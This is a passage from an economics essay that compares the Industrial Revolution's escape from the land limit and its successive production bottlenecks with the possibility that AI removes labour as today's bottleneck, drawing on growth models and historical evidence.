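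Their more useful estimates are of what England would have lost without its own coal. If the coal had been in Ireland or the Netherlands, shipping it would have cost about 3.9 percent of national income. If Europe had had no coal, the English could have imported firewood from the Baltic. Household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of up to 2 percent of national income by the 1860s, and industrial fuel would have added a loss of at least 4 percent if industry had used as much energy as before. Fernihough and O'Rourke cite a later version of the paper that puts the total at no more than 4 percent. Even a 6 percent loss equals only about thirteen years of growth at Broadberry's average rate for 1700 to 1870.

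These figures are evidence against the idea that growth before 1860 would have been impossible without coal. They give much less reason to think that growth could have continued without it afterwards. Clark and Jacks estimate that firewood for English households alone would have needed 25 million acres in the 1860s, almost as much as all the farmland in England, and households burned only about a third of the coal. British coal output was also doubling roughly every 25 years or less, and Clark and Jacks accept that heavier demand would probably have raised the price of Baltic wood. They describe their conclusion about industry as only an interesting suggestion. Wrigley's main question is why growth did not stop, as earlier episodes had, and a modest loss by the 1860s does not answer that question.

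Cotton, the industry with the fastest productivity growth, is the best evidence that industrialisation could begin without steam. Early mills could run on waterwheels, and in 1830 most of Britain's horsepower still came from sources other than steam. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues on such grounds that the Industrial Revolution did not absolutely need steam. Waterwheels use little farmland, but they need suitable stretches of river, and the supply of rivers is fixed. By the first half of the nineteenth century, the cotton industry was the largest user of steam engines.

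The cotton grew on foreign land. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz, whom Wrigley quotes, argues that the New World spared Europe from putting huge numbers of extra workers on its own land. Pomeranz credits both coal and colonies with easing the land limit, so his argument mostly complements the one about coal. Before 1800, England relied on foreign land more for cotton than for food, most of which it still grew at home.

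### Easing a limit and making it matter less

Colonies, imported timber and better farming ease the land limit by providing more land or more output per acre. In the Malthusian model, such gains raise wages only until the population catches up, and they do not change α, the output elasticity of land. Coal helped to lower α, so further population growth reduced wages by less.

Coal too could have worked like extra land if each additional ton had cost much more to dig than the last. It would then have resembled a one-time addition of several million acres of forest, which would have helped only until the population caught up. The low coal rents are evidence that this did not happen before the 1860s. The fixed stock of coal also sets a limit over a longer period, and the economist William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that Britain could not keep increasing its coal use for ever.

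The Neolithic Revolution eased the land limit without removing it. As Wrigley describes it, farming multiplied the number of people an acre could feed many times over, but farmers still got their food, fuel, clothing and draught power from the land. Economies remained organic for thousands of years afterwards. The same distinction applies to AI. Tools that double what each worker can produce would make people richer but leave the economy as dependent on workers as before, whereas machines that can do the work without them would reduce that dependence.

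## Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution and what each implies for AI

Coal explains how England could keep growing on a fixed stock of land, but not why people in Britain built engines to burn it or dug canals to carry it. Historians and economists have offered four main explanations: a new connection between science and craft, a shift towards fewer and better-educated children, the political settlement of 1688, and wages high enough to make machines worth inventing. They differ on what had held growth back, and so on what AI would have to do to repeat the acceleration.

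The timing of productivity growth is a useful check on all four explanations. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that growth began around 1600. In the simplest version of their model, productivity then grew by 3.2 percent per decade until 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810, so neither the Civil War of the 1640s nor the revolution of 1688 produced a visible jump. They put the probability of a start before 1640 at only 59 percent. But if their date is roughly right, anything that happened after 1700 can at most explain why growth continued or sped up.

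### Science and craft

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) divides knowledge into propositional knowledge, about how nature works, and prescriptive knowledge, about how to make or do things. He argues that growth lasts when each kind stimulates the other. In an interview in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), he gives the steam engine as an example. Its inventors relied on seventeenth-century discoveries about steam, atmospheric pressure and the vacuum. In the nineteenth century, Sadi Carnot and others developed thermodynamics by studying steam engines, and Rudolf Diesel then used thermodynamics to design a better engine.

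Such a loop keeps growth going only if it is strong enough. Suppose every 100 discoveries lead to 80 inventions, and every 100 inventions lead to 90 further discoveries. An initial 100 discoveries then lead to 72 more, those lead to 52, and the process dies out after about 357 discoveries in total. If every 100 discoveries led to 120 inventions instead, each round would be 8 percent larger than the last and the process would never stop.

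Koschnick tested the idea in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2026), using the titles of about 286,000 works printed between 1600 and 1800 and short descriptions of patents. English titles then averaged about 55 words and served as summaries. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical English to measure how similar the titles were in meaning. A title counts as innovative if it resembles later work in its field more than earlier work. It counts as borrowing from the other kind of knowledge if it is closer to recent work of that kind than similar earlier titles in its own field were. If Mokyr is right, titles that borrowed more should also be more innovative, but only from the eighteenth century on.

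The results fit this prediction fairly well. Before 1720, technical works that borrowed more from science were less innovative than others in the same field and year, perhaps because the science was often wrong. For example, the belief that nature abhors a vacuum implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but the limit is about ten metres. Between 1740 and 1759, the relationship turned positive, both for technical works that borrowed from science and for scientific works that borrowed from technical ones. By 1760–1779, technical works that borrowed twice as much were about 11 percent more innovative and scientific works 8 percent more. Koschnick repeated the test with more than forty other fields, from poetry to law, and none had as strong an effect in those two decades.

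These are correlations, and the measure of innovation is noisy. Its correlation with citations of patents from 1720 to 1799 is only 0.02. The test also shows only that the two kinds of knowledge helped each other, not that they helped each other enough to sustain the loop.

Textiles are the biggest problem for this account. Koschnick finds no significant effect of science on textile patents, yet productivity grew fastest in cotton. The effect was strongest in industries such as engines, mining, metals and pottery. Econlib describes James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny (a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once), as a tinkerer whose work did not rest on broader scientific principles. The account therefore explains why growth did not fade after the first textile machines better than it explains why growth took off. A loop that turned positive around 1740 also came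 far too late to explain a start in 1600. Mokyr also argues that Europe became steadily more open to new ideas between 1450 and 1750, which fits the date better but is much harder to test.

The AI counterpart is automated research. Mokyr calls AI a fabulous research assistant and places it in a line of scientific instruments that includes X-ray crystallography, which has led to more than 20 Nobel Prizes. He cites GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. In the arithmetic above, a burst of discoveries only makes the first round larger. For a fading process to become a lasting one, each discovery has to lead to more further advances than before. GNoME's crystals therefore matter much more if chemists can quickly make them and learn from how they behave. Mokyr told Aventine that it would be rash to say how AI will change things, and that he would be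 happy if it merely kept society from deteriorating.

### Education and family size

In 2000 the economists Oded Galor and David Weil published a single model of both the Malthusian age and modern growth, an approach economists call unified growth theory. In the model, a larger and better-educated population develops new technology faster. Faster change makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with unfamiliar methods. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating them more, which speeds up technological change again.

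Once a family has enough to live on, parents in the model spend a fixed share of their time on children, so

number of children = s / (b + e)

where s is that share, b is the time it takes to raise any child, and e is the extra time for education. If s is 30 percent and b is 10 percent, parents who provide no education have three children. If education takes another 5 percent per child, they have two. Poorer parents must spend more of their time earning their food, so at first rising incomes lead to more children, as Malthus thought.

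Some of the best evidence for this trade-off comes from Prussia. The economists Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann found in census data that in 1849, decades before the general fall in birth rates, counties with more schooling had lower fertility. They argue that schooling and fertility each influenced the other.

In England, though, the shift came too late to have started the Industrial Revolution. Birth rates did not begin their lasting fall until the 1870s, after more than a century of rapid population growth. Early textile mills also employed many children with little schooling. The theory is much better at explaining why later growth raised incomes instead of only supporting a larger population.

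Population size does not explain the 1600 date either, since England had about as many people in 1300 as in 1630. A defender of the theory could reply that the relevant population is the world's, because ideas cross borders. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that world population growth between 1200 and 1500 implies productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade, too slow for their English estimates to distinguish from zero. The evidence is therefore compatible with this part of the theory but gives it little support.

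A small number of highly skilled people may have mattered before mass schooling did. Koschnick finds that between 1740 and 1779, technical works by fellows of the Royal Society, England's leading scientific society, borrowed about 9 percent more from science than other technical works did. Works by members of the Society of Arts, which promoted practical improvements, borrowed about 13 percent more.

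On this theory, the main question about AI is how it affects the value of human skill. As long as AI needs skilled people to direct it, it could make education more valuable and repeat the earlier pattern. AI that replaces workers would break the pattern. If a machine can do a graduate's job for less, parents gain little by paying for a degree, and new technology no longer depends on them paying for one. Growth could still accelerate, but without the rising value of human skill that accompanied it before.

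### Parliament and property

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which William and Mary replaced James II, made property safer from the Crown. A monarch who needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes found it harder to break promises to lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders trusted the new arrangement. But Gregory Clark found that returns on land and other private assets did not fall after 1688, as they should have if private property had become much safer.

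Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson start their explanation earlier, with Atlantic trade. They argue that merchants who had grown rich from it demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War and the revolution of 1688. Bouscasse and colleagues think this explanation fits their dates for the start of growth well, because trade could have started the growth before the political change. In that case, the new institutions were partly a result of growth.

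In *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* (Works in Progress, 2026), the economist Kara Dimitruk and the editor Ben Southwood argue almost the opposite, that property rights before 1688 were too rigid rather than too weak. A single landowner could block the reorganisation of a village's common land. Inheritance settlements stopped owners from selling, mortgaging or improving their estates. On one estate, nobody cut timber for 67 years because the settlement did not include the right to cut it.

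After 1688 Parliament met every year and had time to change property rights case by case. It had required landowners to agree unanimously to enclosure, the consolidation of scattered strips and common land into private fields, but it gradually lowered the threshold to 90 percent by the 1740s, 80 percent by the 1750s, and 75 percent later in the century. Between 1689 and 1830 it also passed 3,233 acts that each released one estate from its restrictions. Other acts let local groups improve roads and charge tolls, and the cost of moving a ton of goods one mile by road fell from about 1.2 shillings in 1700 to 0.7 in 1800.

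There is good evidence that Parliament became easier to use. *I Intend Therefore to Prorogue* (Dimitruk 2018) finds that the Glorious Revolution removed political barriers to changing property rights. *The Glorious Revolution and Access to Parliament* (Dimitruk 2023) finds that after 1688, bills to free estates were 14 to 27 percentage points more likely to come from gentry families rather than aristocratic ones. *Property Rights, Public Goods, and Economic Development in England* (Bogart and Richardson 2006) uses a database of all acts from 1600 to 1815 and finds that the number altering property rights rose in the century before industrialisation.

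Nobody has established from these counts how much extra output the acts produced. A growing economy also gives landowners more reason to request such acts. Productivity was probably growing well before 1688, and the consent rules for enclosure loosened mostly after 1740, so the acts more likely sustained growth than started it. Dimitruk and Southwood acknowledge that some people lost common rights without adequate compensation.

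This account is compatible with the one about coal. Enclosure only eased the land limit, but canals helped people replace land with coal by making coal cheaper. The Bridgewater canals halved the cost of coal in Manchester.

If vetoes held growth back, AI's effect depends on who has to give permission. An AI system that diagnoses illness better than a doctor changes little where the law requires a doctor's decision, and a power station that AI designs in an afternoon still needs planning approval. Dimitruk and Southwood do not discuss AI, but they compare the old property rights with modern zoning, environmental regulation and protection against dismissal. They propose compensating the people who can block a change, as Parliament often did. AI could create the wealth to pay for this, but it would not by itself remove anyone's veto.

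### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that people invented labour-saving machines in Britain because the machines were profitable there. Growth in the seventeenth century had left Britain with high wages and a large coal industry, so it made sense to replace workers with equipment and fuel. Because Allen takes this earlier growth as given, his theory is consistent with growth having started in 1600, but it does not explain how that growth began.

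The reasoning comes down to one condition. A machine is worth inventing if

number of buyers × (wage × days of work saved − yearly cost of the machine) > cost of inventing it

where the left-hand side is, for simplicity, a single year's gains. Suppose a spinning machine saves 100 days of work a year and costs 600 pence a year to own. Where spinners earn 10 pence a day, each buyer gains 400 pence a year, so 200 buyers would just cover an invention that cost 80,000 pence. Where spinners earn 5 pence a day, each buyer would lose 100 pence, and nobody would bother to invent the machine or even copy it. If engineers later reduce its yearly cost to 300 pence, it pays in both places. This is how Allen explains why other countries adopted British machines only after a delay.

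His best-known evidence is his estimate of the annual return on a spinning jenny, which he put at about 38 percent in England and 2.5 percent in France, with a loss in India.

Critics have challenged the wage data behind such comparisons. Judy Stephenson found that many of the recorded London building wages were rates that contractors charged their customers, and that workers received 20 to 30 percent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that women and children who spun by hand earned little, and that their earnings did not rise much before the spinning jenny appeared. Allen disputes their figures, but their criticism is more damaging than Stephenson's because it concerns the work that the first machines replaced.

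High daily wages also do not necessarily make labour expensive. If an English worker earned 50 percent more than a French one but produced 50 percent more, the labour cost of each yard of cloth was the same, and English employers had no extra incentive to mechanise. Mokyr, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda have argued that British workers were healthier and more skilled. Cheap coal is the stronger part of Allen's theory, since the first steam engines were profitable mainly at coal mines.

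AI could change both sides of the condition. If it does a job directly, it replaces the yearly cost of a machine with the cost of computing power. If it helps engineers write software or design equipment, it lowers the cost of invention, so even a task with only 50 buyers may be worth automating. Both effects are larger where wages are high. If AI pushes wages down as automation spreads, the incentive to automate the remaining jobs could weaken. Mokyr, however, told Aventine that ageing populations and shorter working lives will make workers scarce, which on Allen's reasoning would encourage more labour-saving invention.

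### Judging the same AI system by each account

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society are mostly about how technological change works, not about the technology itself. The four accounts are concrete examples of that disagreement. The table compares two hypothetical systems. One designs new materials as well as the best chemists do but cannot run a laboratory. The other is a warehouse robot that does not invent anything but costs half as much as the rich-country workers it replaces.

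| What held growth back | AI chemist | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak links between science and craft | Decisive, if laboratories can test its designs quickly | Minor |
| Too little education | Minor unless it lowers the value of degrees generally | May make schooling more attractive by reducing pay for work that needs little of it |
| Vetoes over change | Minor, if new factories wait years for permits | Minor, if the law makes dismissals very costly |
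| Labour too cheap for machines to pay | Minor, since it replaces few workers | Decisive in rich countries, minor where wages are very low |

Premise 4, the claim that AI can make labour reproducible, also matters more under some explanations than others. If the link between science and craft was decisive, AI could accelerate growth without ever replacing most workers, as long as it made each discovery lead to more inventions. If vetoes were decisive, growth might still hardly change even once AI could do every job, until lawmakers allowed people to use it.

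## Why removing one bottleneck exposes another

British cotton manufacturers mechanised one step at a time, and each new machine made a different step the bottleneck. AI is also likely to take over tasks unevenly, in which case total output will depend heavily on the tasks that remain slow.

### The cotton sequence

To make cotton cloth, people had to grow and clean the cotton, spin it into yarn, weave the yarn and bleach the cloth. In the early eighteenth century it took roughly four spinners to keep one weaver busy. John Kay's flying shuttle, patented in 1733, let a weaver send the shuttle across the loom by pulling a cord, and roughly doubled a weaver's output. As cotton weavers adopted it in the 1750s and 1760s, yarn ran short.

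Hargreaves built the spinning jenny in about 1764, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, and Samuel Crompton combined features of both in the spinning mule in 1779. The textile historian Harold Catling estimated that a hand spinner in India needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Crompton's first mules cut this to about 2,000 hours, and the power-assisted mules of the 1790s to about 300.

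Weaving was now the slow step. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, wrote that he got the idea for a power loom in 1784, when some Manchester men told him that mills would soon spin more yarn than anyone could weave. He patented a loom the next year, but it worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. In the meantime merchants employed more hand weavers, who numbered over 200,000 by the 1820s. Better looms then spread quickly, to about 100,000 by 1833, and eventually destroyed the hand weavers' trade. Edward Baines, who published a history of the industry in 1835, reported that a very good hand weaver made two pieces of shirting a week, while a young worker with a twelve-year-old helper made eighteen on four power looms.

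Bleaching had also been slow and had taken up land, because bleachers soaked the cloth in sour milk and laid it out in fields for weeks or months. Charles Tennant's bleaching powder of 1799 reduced this to days. Meanwhile, British imports of raw cotton rose from about 5 million pounds a year in the early 1770s to 56 million in 1800. A worker could remove the seeds from only about a pound of American cotton a day by hand, but from about 50 pounds with Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. Picking then became a slow step, and planters forced more enslaved people to pick cotton. Machines did not replace most hand picking until the middle of the twentieth century.

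The yarn shortage lasted perhaps twenty years and the weaving shortage about forty, while cotton picking was still done by hand for some 150 years after the cotton gin.

In 1969 the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that such imbalances direct invention. Wanting to cut costs does little to help inventors choose what to work on, because every step costs money, but they can see where to look when one step holds up all the others. Cartwright's story fits this argument well, but the first spinning machines fit it less well, since Lewis Paul patented one in 1738, before many cotton weavers used the flying shuttle. Spinning already took more labour than weaving, which may have been reason enough to mechanise it.

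### The arithmetic of weak links

Economists call a slow task that other tasks cannot replace a weak link. Suppose output depends on two equally weighted tasks, spinning and weaving, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Then

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of spinning and weaving. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If spinning becomes 10 times as productive, output rises to 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. If spinning becomes infinitely productive, output only doubles. A second tenfold improvement would raise it from 1.82 to just 1.98.

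This example assumes that no spinners become weavers. If they do, the tenfold improvement multiplies output by 2.3 and the infinite one multiplies it by 4. Much of the gain from mechanising a task can therefore come from the work that displaced workers do next.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a more general formula. If tasks that earn a share s of national income become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

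(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies it to four shares of income.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive labour (one third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all tasks | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
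| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7, as an upper limit for this value. In a later article, Jones assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and finds that replacing it would raise output by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives that result when σ, the elasticity between tasks, is 0.2.

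These figures are for the case where displaced workers stay idle. If everyone who did cognitive work instead moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, output would rise by 48 percent rather than 19, with σ at 0.3 and cognitive labour at one third of income. That is still a small gain from an infinite improvement in a third of the economy. By far the largest gains come from automating the last few tasks.

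### Automation without faster growth

When spinning becomes 10 times as productive in the two-task example, its share of income falls from 50 to 9 percent. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, its products become cheaper and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Industries with slow productivity growth still have to match the wages workers could earn elsewhere, so their costs rise and they take up a growing share.

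Computers are a recent case. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income paid to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), use Baumol's idea to explain how automation could continue for two centuries without making growth speed up. In their model, capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest. Automation lets the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so more of each remaining task gets done. If a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks becomes automated each year, the effect is the same as if the workforce grew by

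θ / (1 − σ)

a year. With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year is like adding 2 percent more workers. In their simulation, growth settles at a steady rate and the owners of capital receive about a third of income, even as the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. Labour keeps the other two-thirds because its few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

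This result holds only if automation is the only kind of progress. When Aghion and colleagues also let technology improve generally by 2 percent a year and held capital's share constant, growth accelerated. Their model therefore explains how growth can stay steady despite continual automation, but it gives no reason to expect that it will. When they apply the model to research, partial automation can raise the growth rate, and full automation can produce infinite output in finite time unless new ideas become too hard to find. They note that AI may help researchers search for ideas but wouldn't change which ideas there are to find.

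### How slowly growth might accelerate

To quantify this kind of model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several US industries and in the private business sector as a whole, and to judge how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, businesses had automated about a third of their tasks by 1950 and 81 percent by 2023, which means they automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The productivity of machines grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing tasks without them. If businesses had automated no tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much.

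These estimates depend heavily on the language model's judgements. If the true automation rate was half the estimated rate, the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then project growth under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In both, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation.

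| | AI continues the past pattern | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |

In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the model has left something out, but its results for the years before that point are still informative. Growth of nearly 10 percent a year would be about five times the long-run US rate.

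Jones and Tonetti marked these March figures as preliminary, and they have since changed. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case, while the slow case barely moves.

The slow case is also less secure than its modest numbers suggest. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas with a ratio that is approximately

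(yearly improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth

Growth eventually explodes if the ratio is above 1. In the slow case, with σ at 0.3, the ratio is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or just under 1. With σ at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, it is 1.3. An elasticity well within the range of published estimates for capital and labour would therefore make growth eventually explode even in the slow case.

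They also vary what happens to the last few tasks. People may always do 3 percent of them, people's share may shrink towards zero without reaching it, or machines may eventually do everything. In the slow case, the three growth paths look the same for 75 years. After that, if some tasks stay human, growth falls towards the rate at which people improve, and if none do, it explodes. So decades of steady growth would not show that the remaining weak links were permanent, much as steady wages in the hypothetical farm economy did not show that workshops were about to become worthwhile.

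### When AI can do the slow tasks too

Jones and Tonetti agree with their critics that tasks requiring people will stop limiting growth once machines can do them. They disagree about how soon that will happen. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement to different expectations about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with new limits that are more like energy than labour.

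The data behind the slower projections end in 2023 or earlier, so they contain little evidence about recent AI. That is a good reason to doubt that automation will continue at its old rate, but it does not show when capable robots will arrive.

Rosenberg's argument points to another weakness in the projections. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that firms have strong incentives to aim innovation at the bottlenecks. Cartwright aimed his loom at a bottleneck, but it took more than thirty years to become important, so incentives to fix a bottleneck can be strong for decades before anyone succeeds.

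In a model by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can also accelerate without full automation if the set of human tasks shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the idea to AI research and finds that, with a fixed number of researchers and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the human-only tasks quickly enough and also gets more research done per unit of computing power. Without the efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more tasks and do less of each. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough because the remaining human tasks would still limit progress.

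Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. A return of 2 would mean that doubling cumulative research effort doubles the measured quantity twice. From data on recent AI progress, he estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in four-fifths of the simulations, so AI research may be limited by how efficiently AI uses computing power rather than by tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could be a further bottleneck.

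### Checking as the new slow step

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (May 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that AI is already creating a bottleneck of its own. He writes that earlier computers made it faster to calculate and find information, and that spreadsheets did not make up their arithmetic. AI produces finished text or code that can look right when it is wrong, so someone accountable for the result has to check it. That takes the expertise AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra work a verification tax.

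Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief and four hours to check an AI draft. Even if the draft appears instantly, the lawyer can work at most two and a half times as fast. If checking takes eleven hours, the lawyer loses time by using the AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy and argues that the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation, limits growth.

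Frey cites two studies that fit this view. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14 percent, in a job where answers are fairly standard and easy to judge. In the other, a randomised trial by the AI evaluation group METR using tools from early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19 percent longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Programming agents have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with AI now, but it is better evidence of how they spend their time once AI writes the code.

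Frey also gives an example from law. The Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court that contained fabricated citations and other AI-generated errors. The opposing lawyers caught the mistakes, which the firm's own review had missed. One case is little evidence of how often such errors get through.

Software can also do some of the checking. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a formally written proof, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem and whether the theorem is interesting. In an abstract reproduced by Taylor (2026) in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, Jones similarly notes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Verification will therefore remain a bottleneck only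 if AI stays much worse at such judgements than at producing the work. Frey's examples show only that verification was a bottleneck with the tools people had.

If review remains a bottleneck, it will be harder to relieve than the shortage of weavers was. Merchants could recruit more hand weavers because people learned plain weaving fairly quickly, but reviewing legal work or software well takes years of practice. Frey warns that firms that let AI write first drafts may hire and train fewer junior staff, leaving fewer people able to check its work.

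## Whether labour is today's bottleneck and whether AI can remove it

A modern economy can use its output to make more machines, offices and power stations, but not more workers. Premise 3, that labour is now the bottleneck, rests on this difference, and Premise 4 is that AI can remove the difference.

### Why more capital is not enough

Suppose capital has an output elasticity of 0.35 and labour one of 0.65:

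Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65

If technology and the workforce stay the same, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2^0.35, or about 27 percent more. Twice as much equipment then wears out each year, but the country has only 27 percent more output with which to replace it.

Suppose a country saves 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and its capital is initially worth three years' output. Capital grows until it is worth four years' output, when replacing worn-out capital uses up all the savings. By then the capital stock has grown by 56 percent but output by only 17 percent. If the country saved 30 percent instead, output would rise by 45 percent before growth stopped.

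Rich countries have escaped the limit that labour places on output by making each worker more productive. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek put this improvement at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. They also explain that inventors concentrate on it because the scarcer input limits output, so improving that input is usually most profitable.

Labour's share of US output was 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by the news site GDN Online. If that share equals labour's output elasticity, US output now depends on labour about as much as English output depended on land in 1760, for which Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a land elasticity of 0.54. This comparison reasonably supports premise 3, although the two numbers come from very different methods.

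### What machine workers change

If AI systems and robots can do the same work as people, the formula becomes

Y = A × K^0.35 × (L + M)^0.65

where M is the number of machine workers. Once they far outnumber people, doubling K and M together doubles output, because 0.35 and 0.65 add up to 1. Growth can then continue at a steady rate even if technology stands still:

growth rate = saving rate × yearly output per dollar of capital and machines − fraction that wears out each year

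Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that enough hardware and electricity to match one human brain cost about $15,000 at the time. They calculate that if such a system could do an average US worker's job, reinvesting 20 percent of output would be enough for growth of 30 percent a year. With heavy wear and tear, the reinvested share would have to be 40 percent.

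This result is sensitive to the cost of a machine worker. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, which is within the range of estimates they cite, a machine worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produces. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial robot system for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, and adding one to every machine worker raises the required saving rate in their formula from 20 to about 83 percent. Computing hardware has been halving in price roughly every two and a half years, so cheaper hardware may offset the tenfold increase in computation within a decade. Whether robot bodies remain an obstacle depends on how quickly their price falls.

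### Automating research as well

AI could also speed up growth by improving technology, but new ideas become harder to find as productivity rises. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort has to rise by about 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in productivity to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

At present research effort depends on the number of people, so in the long run productivity can grow only a third as fast as the population. If machines did the research but production still needed workers, research effort would grow with output instead, and long-run productivity growth would rise to half the rate of population growth. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, productivity growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year, which is too small an increase to amount to a new industrial revolution.

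The outcome changes if machines take over most production too. A 1 percent rise in productivity raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. Capital ends up higher by

1 / (1 − capital's output elasticity) percent

With an elasticity of 0.35, that is about 1.5 percent, half of the 3 percent that research needs. With an elasticity of two-thirds, it is exactly 3 percent. Above two-thirds, each improvement makes possible more research than the next one requires, so growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu find almost the same threshold, 0.68.

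Automated research could still produce a long burst of progress before production reaches that threshold. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. The 3 percent figure may also be too pessimistic, because it comes from a period when expanding research meant hiring more people, which lowered their average ability. With AI, a company can copy its best researcher instead.

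Restrepo gets a milder result, in which automated science raises the growth rate but does not make it explode. This is because he takes the growth of computing power as given, while Trammell and Korinek let a richer economy build more of it.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Both calculations describe an economy where machines already do the work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how an economy could reach that point. It divides work into small, unchanging tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do tasks up to a computation limit that rises steadily, and people do the rest. Tasks are hard to replace with one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5), and machines can do 61 percent of them at the start.

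| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | About 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Rises to 18% a year, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
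| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Fast at first, then slower | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

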